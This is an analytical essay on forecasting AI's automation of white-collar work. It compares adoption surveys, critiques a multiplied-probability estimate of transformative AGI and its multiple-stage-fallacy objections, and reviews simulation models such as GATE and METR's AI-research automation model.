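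Other surveys measure different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms. Gallup surveys American employees, and published its latest results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). McKinsey asks companies about profits in *The state of AI in 2026* (August). Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults whether AI now did work that they used to give to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises that survey.

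| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
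| Epoch AI and Ipsos, published August 2026 | US workers who give AI tasks that once went to another person | about 20% |
| McKinsey, published August 2026 | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

A forecaster could start an adoption curve at 16% or 69% and cite a respectable survey for either. The Epoch and Ipsos question comes closest to measuring work that people have handed over, because it asks about tasks that another person used to do. But someone who has given AI a single task counts the same as someone who has stopped hiring contractors altogether. Given the sample size, the true figure could also easily be two percentage points higher or lower.

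McKinsey's 37% had not risen since its previous survey, although use of AI was growing. Companies may be spending their savings from AI on the technology itself, or using it for work that has little effect on profits. The effect may also take longer to appear, because a firm has to pay for integration and training before it can reorganise.

### Why use is not replacement

More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Time spent using AI is also becoming a poor measure of how much work AI does, since an agent can work all night after five minutes of instruction. The three-part model requires the share of work that AI does without a person in charge. If all businesses were the same size, and a quarter of them used AI for a tenth of their office work with a person in charge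 of half of that, AI would do only about 1% of all office work by itself.

Radiology shows how long that share can stay low. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports. AI took over parts of the scan reading while an ageing population needed more scans.

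Whether a job survives depends partly on how easily its tasks can be separated. In the 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. A firm can have AI translate a manual and lose nothing, but if it has AI draft a difficult client letter, the lawyer who signs it may still have to read the whole file.

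Employment figures show little replacement so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey also saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

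These answers are weak evidence about how much work organisations have handed over, because a firm can give AI many hours of work and keep all its staff by moving them to other tasks. They also describe a period when AI could rarely finish a whole project. But if managers plan to cut only 0.7% of jobs in three years, they probably aren't planning the reorganisation that would let AI do half the work by then.

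### McKinsey's model of automation

The McKinsey Global Institute's method resembles the three-part model, but uses cost in place of compute. It begins with technical potential, the share of work hours that existing technology could in theory automate. Yee and colleagues divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities and listed the human capabilities that each activity requires. They then compared those capabilities with what technology can do, including technology that exists only in laboratories. They concluded that AI agents and other software could do 44% of US work hours and robots another 13%, or 57% in total.

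Non-physical work makes up about two-thirds of all work hours, and software could do roughly two-thirds of it. Most of the remaining non-physical work depends on social and emotional skills. This estimate measures separate activities and dates from late 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI.

The second step is to compare costs, because an organisation has little reason to automate an activity if developing, installing and running the system costs more than the wages it saves. The last step is to plot an adoption curve for each occupation, with faster and slower scenarios. To estimate the economic value of automation in 2030, Yee and colleagues multiply each occupation's employment, wages and expected adoption, then add up the results. Their midpoint scenario gives $2.9 trillion a year for the United States.

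In September 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) projected that AI could automate more than half of US work hours by 2035, and about 80% of the hours in office and administrative support (Estrada, 2026, *McKinsey*, Fortune). In management and law, where judgment and accountability matter more, MGI expects AI to help people more often than it replaces them.

The projection for 2035 is close to the 57% of hours that technology could already automate in 2025, so it makes most sense as a forecast of what organisations will have adopted. To automate half of all hours, organisations would have to adopt almost 90% of the technical potential if it stayed at 57%, but only 63% if it rose to 80%. We therefore can't tell from the headline figure alone whether adoption is fast or slow.

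The share of jobs lost would be smaller than the share of hours automated. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the projection, estimates that automation could reduce the demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, less than a quarter of current employment. It projects that growth elsewhere in the economy will create demand for more than 40 million jobs. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, but the estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly organisations adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

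MGI's figures are consistent with AI doing about half of white-collar work by the mid-2030s. They give little support to any date by which AI would do all of it, since even in office administration a fifth of today's hours would remain.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide progress into invention, such as a better way to train models; innovation, which turns the invention into products; adoption by people and firms; and diffusion, when organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of it. Lessons from each step are needed to improve the earlier ones. A chess program could improve in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to learn from driving on real roads. If office work is more like driving, developers can't finish the AI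 until organisations have started using it.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to run a long trial before trusting the next tool, even if that one is much better.

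They also expect people to keep supervising AI, because someone has to specify what it should do and take responsibility for the results. As AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs would consist of controlling it. If they are right, AI might never do all white-collar work, because supervision is itself white-collar work.

*Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about the essay, suggests two replies. First, firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to the job as it is. Second, even if most firms hesitate, a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt it anyway and could then outcompete the rest. The post compares these early adopters to Uber, which ignored taxi laws while it expanded.

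The second reply is stronger because it doesn't require any existing firm to change. A new accounting company with five employees and thousands of agents has no departments to reorganise. It would still need customers who trust it and insurance for its mistakes. A similar company in medicine or law would also need licences, which a regulator that wants to protect the profession can refuse. Competition could therefore greatly speed up the automation of bookkeeping or marketing but have little effect on automation in courts and hospitals.

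In the post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a less specific reply, oliviahelens argues that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that organisations will adopt AI quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the case for rapid change in an article with Rishi Bommasani, published in November 2026. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

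They also want to remove some obstacles. Clinical trials take years, for example, so AI that discovers drugs faster won't cure patients much sooner unless regulators can also make testing faster. Reforms like this would shorten the adoption delay without any improvement in AI. A forecaster who bases adoption delays on the history of electricity or the cloud assumes that governments and firms won't make such changes, even though the potential gains are much larger this time.

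The survey evidence fits the slow view so far, but it can't settle the dispute because no organisation has yet been able to buy AI that can do 90% of office jobs. Fast adoption is most plausible for the first half of white-collar work, where firms have already connected AI to their systems and few laws restrict its use. A gap of three to ten years would be reasonable for that half. For 99%, even the Bass case with twice the usual imitation adds almost six years to that gap, and the textbook values add 11.

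## A product of ten probabilities and the objections to it

The best-known forecast made by multiplying the probabilities of several requirements is a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest on the future of AI held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and put the chance of it by 2043 at 0.4%.

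They fixed a date, estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied these conditional probabilities.

| Type | Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Software | AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Hardware | Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
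| Hardware | Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Hardware | Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Sociopolitical | Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Sociopolitical | AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Sociopolitical | Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Sociopolitical | Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
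| Sociopolitical | Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps reduce the probability to about 1%, and the last five reduce it further, by a factor of less than three. "Derail" here means to delay transformative AGI beyond 2043. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, but the chance that war would cause such a delay at only 30%.

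The lowest probability, for running costs, comes from a comparison with the brain. They estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. An early AGI might need far fewer or far more, so they considered a range of about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ and asked how much of that computation $25 an hour would buy by 2043.

The estimate depends heavily on the deadline. The same paper gives a 41% chance by 2100, a hundred times higher. In the later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders guessed 3% by 2053.

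### Taking out the robots

White-collar work does not need robots, so a forecaster can remove the robot step, which raises the product from 0.40% to 0.67%. Removing the cost step instead would raise it to 2.5%.

Some of the other probabilities should also rise. Sanders defended the 40% for fast learning with examples such as driving a car and teaching children to swim, which an office worker's replacement would never have to do. Automating only office work would also take fewer chips. But raising both probabilities to 80% brings the result to only 2.3%.

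The paper also has no step for adoption. The ten steps allow for regulation blocking AI, but otherwise they lead to AI that could do the work cheaply and on a large scale, whether or not any organisation has handed the work over to it. To forecast the work that AI actually does, a forecaster has to add an adoption step. If that step has a 60% chance, the same as the step for robots, the result is back to 0.4%.

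### Are all ten steps necessary?

Several people on the forum doubted that AGIs would have to learn faster than humans. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a person can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years and become a researcher in twenty, and 2043 was twenty years away. Thousands of copies of an AI can also practise at the same time. Another commenter added that developers can copy a trained AI immediately, while a doctor has to spend years in medical school because nobody can copy a senior colleague's knowledge.

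Sanders replied that fast learning would matter if the algorithms arrived late. If developers invented them in 2038, only a few years would be left to train AI for nearly every job. Parallel practice helps little when feedback has to come from the real world. As an example, Sanders noted that companies rarely hire chief executives with less than two years' experience, however many books they have read. The argument is good for senior managers, who may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, but weak for bookkeeping, where the work can be checked by whether the accounts balance.

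Another commenter thought that an expensive superhuman AI should count as transformative, since the contest was mainly about the dangers of AI. Removing the steps for cost and robots raises the product to 4%, and also removing the step for chips and power raises it to 9%. A forecast of office automation can't drop the cost step so easily, because no employer will pay $1,000 an hour for data entry.

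Christiano objected mainly to multiplying the probabilities. Most of the steps are matters of degree, and success in one can make up for a shortfall in another. A better algorithm needs fewer chips, and a more capable AI can manage with a clumsier robot. Christiano thought that the machine learning methods of 2013 could do more or less anything those of 2023 could, given much more computing power and some adjustment, so it is unclear what it would mean to have the algorithms but not the compute.

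Christiano compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will be above its average by assuming that each number has to be above its own average. That gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%. The right answer is 50%, since a high number can offset a low one.

Sanders answered that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, but that doesn't help in this example. If the five numbers are independent, each has a 50% chance of being above average whatever the others are, so 3% is the correct probability that all five are, but that is not the probability in question. Conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed together, but not for the possibility that the outcome doesn't require every step to succeed.

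How much this matters for white-collar work depends on the step. Algorithms, chips and running costs can offset one another, so it would be better to estimate each as a quantity and calculate whether they suffice together. Legal permission is different, because cheaper chips won't remove a court's requirement that a human lawyer sign each filing.

### Events that speed things up

Five of the ten steps cover events that could slow AI down, but none covers events that could speed it up. One commenter suggested adding three such events: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and rapid economic growth that attracts much more investment. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing the 2043 deadline to be met when it would otherwise be missed, the chance that at least one would do so is 14%, and the overall forecast would rise from 0.4%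 to just over 14%. Even at 1% each, the forecast would be about 3%.

The commenter saw a weakness in this calculation. An investment boom is unlikely to make up a delay of decades, but a short war could easily make a world miss a deadline it would otherwise have met by only a year. The 5% may therefore be much too high on the paper's own assumptions. But when the result is as low as 0.4%, even small omissions can multiply it several times.

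The paper had already said that it did not neglect alternative paths, because its steps were general and did not depend on any particular algorithm or design. Sanders nevertheless conceded that it had given such paths no explicit probability, that including them was "very reasonable", and that doing so would lead to much higher numbers. This was probably the most damaging concession in the discussion, because the paper's central claim was that the chance is below 1%.

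### How conditional the probabilities were

A product of properly conditional probabilities already includes any correlation between the ten steps, so some readers were wrong to object, on arithmetic grounds, that correlation makes the joint probability higher than the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had adjusted for correlation. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, assumes a world that is already close to AGI and building factories much faster than today, and Sanders said the figure would have been far lower without that assumption. They also assumed that such a world would have a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

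A better objection is that the adjustments were too small. The step on wars assumes that the world has already increased chip production massively, and it has probably done so in many countries. An invasion of Taiwan, which made nearly all advanced AI chips in 2023, would therefore do less harm. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might have been too closely tied to where factories were at the time.

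The estimate for depressions has a similar problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 10% chance of a severe depression within 20 years, and that about half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. One commenter thought the share that would cause such a delay was closer to one in ten, because patents, research papers and the size of AI models had shown no obvious slowdown after past financial crises, and because investors would be especially reluctant to abandon a technology that was already doing a large share of human work.

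The order of the steps caused more confusion. If the first five have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success will probably come just before the deadline. One commenter argued that this leaves almost no time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards. Sanders replied that such events happen earlier and delay the other steps, and that a delay of a few years is enough to miss the deadline when AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2041.

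That reply is consistent, but it makes the last five probabilities depend on the first five. If the technology is likely to be ready by 2033, a war would have to delay it by ten years instead of two for it to miss the deadline. So anyone who raises the probabilities for algorithms and cost should also raise the probabilities that wars, pandemics and depressions won't derail it. The paper invited readers to insert their own numbers and predicted that they would find it hard to get above 10%, but this is much easier if they raise the related probabilities together.

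### The multiple-stage fallacy

A more general objection is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

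Yudkowsky distinguishes three errors. First, forecasters use unconditional probabilities, or condition on the earlier steps succeeding but adjust too little. Second, they overlook other routes to the outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident. A long list of steps then produces a low total even when every step is very likely, which also gives a sceptic a reason to lengthen the list.

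The table shows the effect of the last error.

| Chance of each step | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives 11% if each step has an 80% chance and 60% if each has a 95% chance. Few people can tell whether a future event has an 80% or a 95% chance, yet that choice decides whether the forecast is pessimistic or optimistic. The difference matters much less with three steps, which is an advantage of splitting white-collar automation into only capability, compute and adoption.

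Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change the overall probability. If adoption has an 80% chance and a forecaster splits it into release, integration, reorganisation and legal permission, the four conditional probabilities must average about 95%. A forecaster who assigns each a reasonable-sounding 80% will get 41% for adoption, without having learned anything new about it.

The error about conditioning is harder to avoid. In the 2043 forecast, the first three steps have a combined chance of 3.8%, and the other seven have a combined chance of about 10% if those three succeed. But a forecaster who saw the first three succeed would have good reason to think their whole view of AI had been too pessimistic, including their view of the remaining steps. Forecasters have difficulty imagining that much surprise in advance, which makes it hard to raise the later probabilities far enough.

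Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that it would take many more examples to show whether splitting a forecast helps or hurts. Businesses regularly use the method to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers, and do much better with it than without it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who had recalled in a discussion of Kaufman's Facebook post that the tournament's top forecasters used the method all the time.

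Two examples are weak evidence. Only Silver's forecast has an outcome, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But the website comparison is not much better, because a company can count how many visitors reach each page, while nobody has such data for the invention of AGI. Every number in the cascade is therefore a judgment, and all ten can be wrong in the same direction.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an event seem too likely. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one happens. The same objection applies to the three events that raised the 2043 forecast to 14%, since someone could easily think of seven more.

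Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked critics to name the routes they had missed or the probabilities they had set too low. Sanders also rejected the accusation of overconfidence, saying that the product was small precisely because the estimates for the individual steps were so uncertain. That is true of the calculation, but Yudkowsky was warning about this same effect. Being unsure about ten steps should not make anyone 99.6% sure of the result unless all ten are necessary.

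### The steps since 2023

The cost step has changed the most. As Christiano quotes it, the paper required software and hardware to improve at least 100,000-fold on the cost efficiency of the time, or of the brain. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year, which implies a decline of about 2,200-fold in three years. At that rate, a 100,000-fold decline would take four and a half years, until about the end of 2027. The comparison is loose because nobody can measure the price of a performance level that AI has not reached.

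Claude Fable 5 currently does an hour of human work for $50 to $250. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, that will drop below the $25 threshold in about three to eleven months. But Fable 5 can't yet do all white-collar work, and the first AI that can may cost much more. In Ryan Greenblatt's example, an AI that matches a top expert costs $3,000 an hour. At the recent rate, that would fall to $25 in just under two years. If only hardware improved, by 50% a year, the same drop would take about twelve years, so even a system that arrived at that price in 2030 would meet the threshold by 2042.

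Evidence in 2023 already suggested that the brain was a poor guide to cost. Christiano pointed out that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If driving takes 1% of the brain, the paper's estimate implies that it should need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, at least 10,000 times as many. Sanders replied that the cars still coped badly with new cities and unusual situations, and that driving as well as a person might take far more computation. But he was willing to lower the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of 10 or 100, which he thought would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. That change alone would have raised the overall probability only to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

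If AI can do white-collar work at all by the late 2030s, 95% now seems a reasonable probability for the cost step for that work. A probability of 16% was too low even given the evidence at the time, although strictly speaking the paper's threshold has not been met, because it also covers physical work.

The probabilities for the two software steps should also be higher. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that slow learning has not held AI back where a computer can score the results. But models still fail Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, and they learn poorly on the job. A forecaster might now give 85% to the algorithms and 90% to fast enough learning. Chips and power could get 90%, since the hardware for all knowledge work should exist by the mid-2030s even if the system needs a hundred times as much computation as today's open models. The main risk is that investment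 falls.

The chances of avoiding wars, pandemics and depressions rise because there is more time to recover from them before 2043. The paper's scenario for AI-caused delay was an expensive superintelligence that warns people to slow down. Instead, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to doubt whether their companies can safely release their strongest models. This is a reason to leave the chance of avoiding regulation at 70% and slightly lower the chance of avoiding AI-caused delay.

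| Step | All work, 2023 paper | White-collar work, rough figures for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 90% |
| Less than $25 an hour | 16% | 95% |
| Robots | 60% | not needed |
| Chips and power | 46% | 90% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No AI-caused delay | 90% | 85% |
| No derailment by wars | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 97% |
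| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 97% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **33%** |

The new total is about 50 times the 0.67% that came from removing the robots alone, and the cost step accounts for a factor of six. It is still very sensitive to small changes. Adding two percentage points to each of the nine figures would raise it to 40%, and subtracting two would lower it to 27%. It also leaves out adoption. Even if AI could do nearly all white-collar work cheaply and at scale by 2043, organisations might not have handed it over by then. If the chance that they had were 50%, the chance that AI would be doing the work would be about 16%.

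## Models in which the requirements drive one another

Capability, compute and adoption affect one another. More computing power helps developers build better AI, revenue from better AI pays for more computing power, and AI can speed up both AI research and the work of installing AI. Several researchers have simulated some of these links, though no model covers them all.

### How each requirement affects the others

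Developers need chips to train models and test new ideas, and the money for chips increasingly comes from customers. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, about a year of progress at the current rate. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking has also risen, from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

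Only organisations that use AI pay for it, so faster adoption funds more chips and larger training runs, which brings forward both the compute date and the capability date. Slower adoption can delay both dates, because investors lose confidence and developers then buy fewer chips and release their next models later.

AI can speed up AI research long before most organisations have adopted it. Developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons can therefore still use it for research, but loses the revenue from selling it.

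Other links between the requirements delay automation. Training and customers compete for the same chips, and the competition will get worse if larger data centres take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year to the lead time. On that assumption, a very large cluster would be ready around 2035 instead of around 2030. Developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would keep capability on schedule but leave fewer chips to run the finished models.

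Greater capability can also lead to delays if it alarms governments, or the developers themselves, into slowing down.

Finally, a single shock can delay all three requirements. A ban on large training runs would hold back capability and give investors less reason to build data centres. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips, and a market crash would leave both developers and their customers with less to spend.

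A forecaster can easily count such a shock too many times. In the earlier example, three independent dates each had a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years. Adding a 20% chance of a shock that delays all three by five years lowers each requirement's chance of arriving by 2035 from 50% to 43%. Multiplying those three chances gives an 8% chance that all three arrive by then. The correct answer is 10%, because there is an 80% chance of no shock, in which case the original 12.5% still applies.

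### What the models cover

Five models simulate parts of this system. Tom Davidson described the oldest in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *GATE* extends a similar approach to the whole economy. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) focuses on AI that automates AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, reduces that model from 33 parameters to eight. Korinek and colleagues' economic scenarios start from assumed paths for capability and adoption.

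| Model | Capability | Compute | Adoption | What the forecast refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Simulated | Simulated | Left out, but organisations must be able to adapt within a year | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
| *GATE* | Simulated | Simulated | Immediate wherever it pays | AI can do all tasks, including physical ones |
| METR | Simulated for AI research | Growth fixed in advance | Left out | AI does over 99% of AI research |
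| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Simulated for AI research, then extended roughly to other work | Growth fixed in advance | Left out | AI replaces a developer's programmers; later, AI matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues | Assumed path | Part of general capital | Assumed path | Share of work done with AI in 2030, and its economic effects |

None of the five simulates how long organisations take to hand over work. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* includes all three requirements, but the user sets each one separately, so the model can't show what would happen if slow adoption led investors to stop building. In its fastest scenario, people have almost no cognitive work left by 2034, and the work AI does still uses well under the whole supply of compute. The post concludes that hardware will limit automation only if many extremely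 valuable tasks need enormous amounts of computation.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighted by the tasks' economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could make them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough hardware to replace everyone who does the tasks. The end point therefore requires capability and compute, but not adoption. It also covers more than white-collar work, because cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs such as plumbing.

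Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all of these tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, with a plausible range from 10 times to 100 million times. The effective compute of the largest training run is the amount spent, multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by the quality of the algorithms. In a rough calculation, it grows about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer claim a larger share of the world's chips. At the average rate of a little over threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

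This calculation leaves out any help from AI. A fuller simulation, which adds more bottlenecks but still excludes AI's help, gives a time of about 12 years. When AI automates part of software research, hardware research and the wider economy, the time falls to about five years, so automation makes progress 2.4 times as fast on average.

When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, the median time from partial to full automation fell to 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. One reason is that hardware and software research may be easier to automate than other work. Another is that the compute gap between partial and full automation can't be large if AGI is easy to build. If AGI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, for example, the gap can't exceed 100-fold. Early AGI therefore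 tends to occur with a short period between partial and full automation, and a forecaster who sampled the two independently would miss this correlation.

The simulation leaves out delays in deploying AI and possible sudden jumps in capability. Davidson adjusted for these by eye, which left the median at about three years but gave a 20% chance of more than ten years. The model's median year for AGI was 2043, a decade earlier than in Bio Anchors, although both used the same distribution for the computation needed to train AGI.

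Faster progress in capability brings adoption forward by a smaller amount. Suppose companies need ten years to reorganise, starting when AI can do a fifth of their work. If AI takes 12 years to get from a fifth of the work to all of it, companies will have finished reorganising by then, and full automation will take 12 years. If AI takes only five years, companies will need another five to finish, and full automation will take ten. Capability arrives seven years sooner in the second case, but full automation arrives only two years sooner. Faster AI progress therefore lengthens the diffusion gap, unless AI also speeds up the reorganisation.

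### Investment that responds to automation

In *GATE*, global investment in AI depends on its expected returns. The AI development module converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module calculates which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" the chips can run. The macroeconomic module calculates how much AI, people and other resources produce together, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

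The share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do, C₀ is the level of effective compute at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. Each tenth of those tasks, including the last, therefore requires about a 2.5-fold increase. That is optimistic for a forecast of all white-collar work, given how slowly reliability improves on the MIT tasks.

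Developers can also make up for a smaller training run, within limits, by spending more computation on each task. In one of *GATE*'s examples, using 100 times as much computation to run a model raises its capability as much as using ten times as much to train it. Plentiful hardware can therefore bring the capability date forward, but the first systems with that capability will be expensive to run. Greenblatt's expert AIs, which cost several times as much as the people they replace, are an extreme case.

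In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes all the decisions, including which tasks to automate, to maximize household consumption over time. The planner automates a task as soon as AI can do it and the benefits exceed the costs. No firm has to negotiate a contract or rewrite job descriptions, and no law reserves work for lawyers or judges. People whose tasks AI takes over either move to other tasks instantly (the default) or never work again. *GATE* therefore omits the adoption requirement almost entirely, although costs can still delay automation.

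The results reflect the planner's foresight. *GATE* projects that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025, and that much of it would come before AI produced much revenue. In the model, even if returns to research are modest, effective compute grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades. During the transition, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average rate of about 3% a year. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under *GATE*'s median settings.

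The planner is less cautious than real investors. With the default settings, it immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. That is nearly $20 trillion a year, about 20 times the industry's actual capital spending. Users can make the planner more cautious by adding uncertainty about whether automation will stall before AI can do everything, or by lowering the returns to research to reflect the benefits that go to competitors. Both changes reduce investment and slow automation.

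*GATE* has other limitations that affect its dates in different directions. It leaves out the supply of training data, which could make its dates too early. It also treats all algorithmic progress as a gain in efficiency, so a breakthrough that suddenly made new tasks possible could bring automation sooner than the model projects. Because one planner stands in for all companies, the model can't represent a developer that holds back its best system or rushes to beat a rival. It also assumes that software can do physical work without robots, which is unrealistic but matters less for office work.

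### AI that automates AI research

AI research is the part of white-collar work with the most direct effect on capability. METR's model combines two equations. The first gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the amount of human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that remain, so when AI has automated 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. The second equation links automation to effective compute, which is C multiplied by S:

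f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the research, and v is how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

The feedback from automation to research progress is modest. With α at 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, automating 90% of research tasks speeds up progress 1.6-fold, and automating 99% speeds it up 2.5-fold. Most of the growth in research output comes from additional compute.

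METR assumes that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks by January 2026. Effective compute was then growing 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from more hardware and fivefold from better algorithms. If that rate continued, and the other inputs were in the middle of METR's ranges, AI would automate 99% of AI research in the second half of 2031. The full simulation gives a median of late 2032 (mid-2032 in the list of observations). This is later because hardware growth slows after 2029 and better algorithms become harder to find, which automated research only partly offsets.

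The S-shaped curve in the second equation also makes the last tasks hard to automate. Going from 90% to 99% automation takes slightly more growth in effective compute than going from 50% to 90%, and AI never reaches 100%. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption. The parameter values are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa thinks testing the model against past data is probably infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

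The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has three stages. AI first replaces an AI developer's entire coding staff, a milestone called Automated Coder. It then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. METR built a simpler version partly because changing one parameter of the larger model could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

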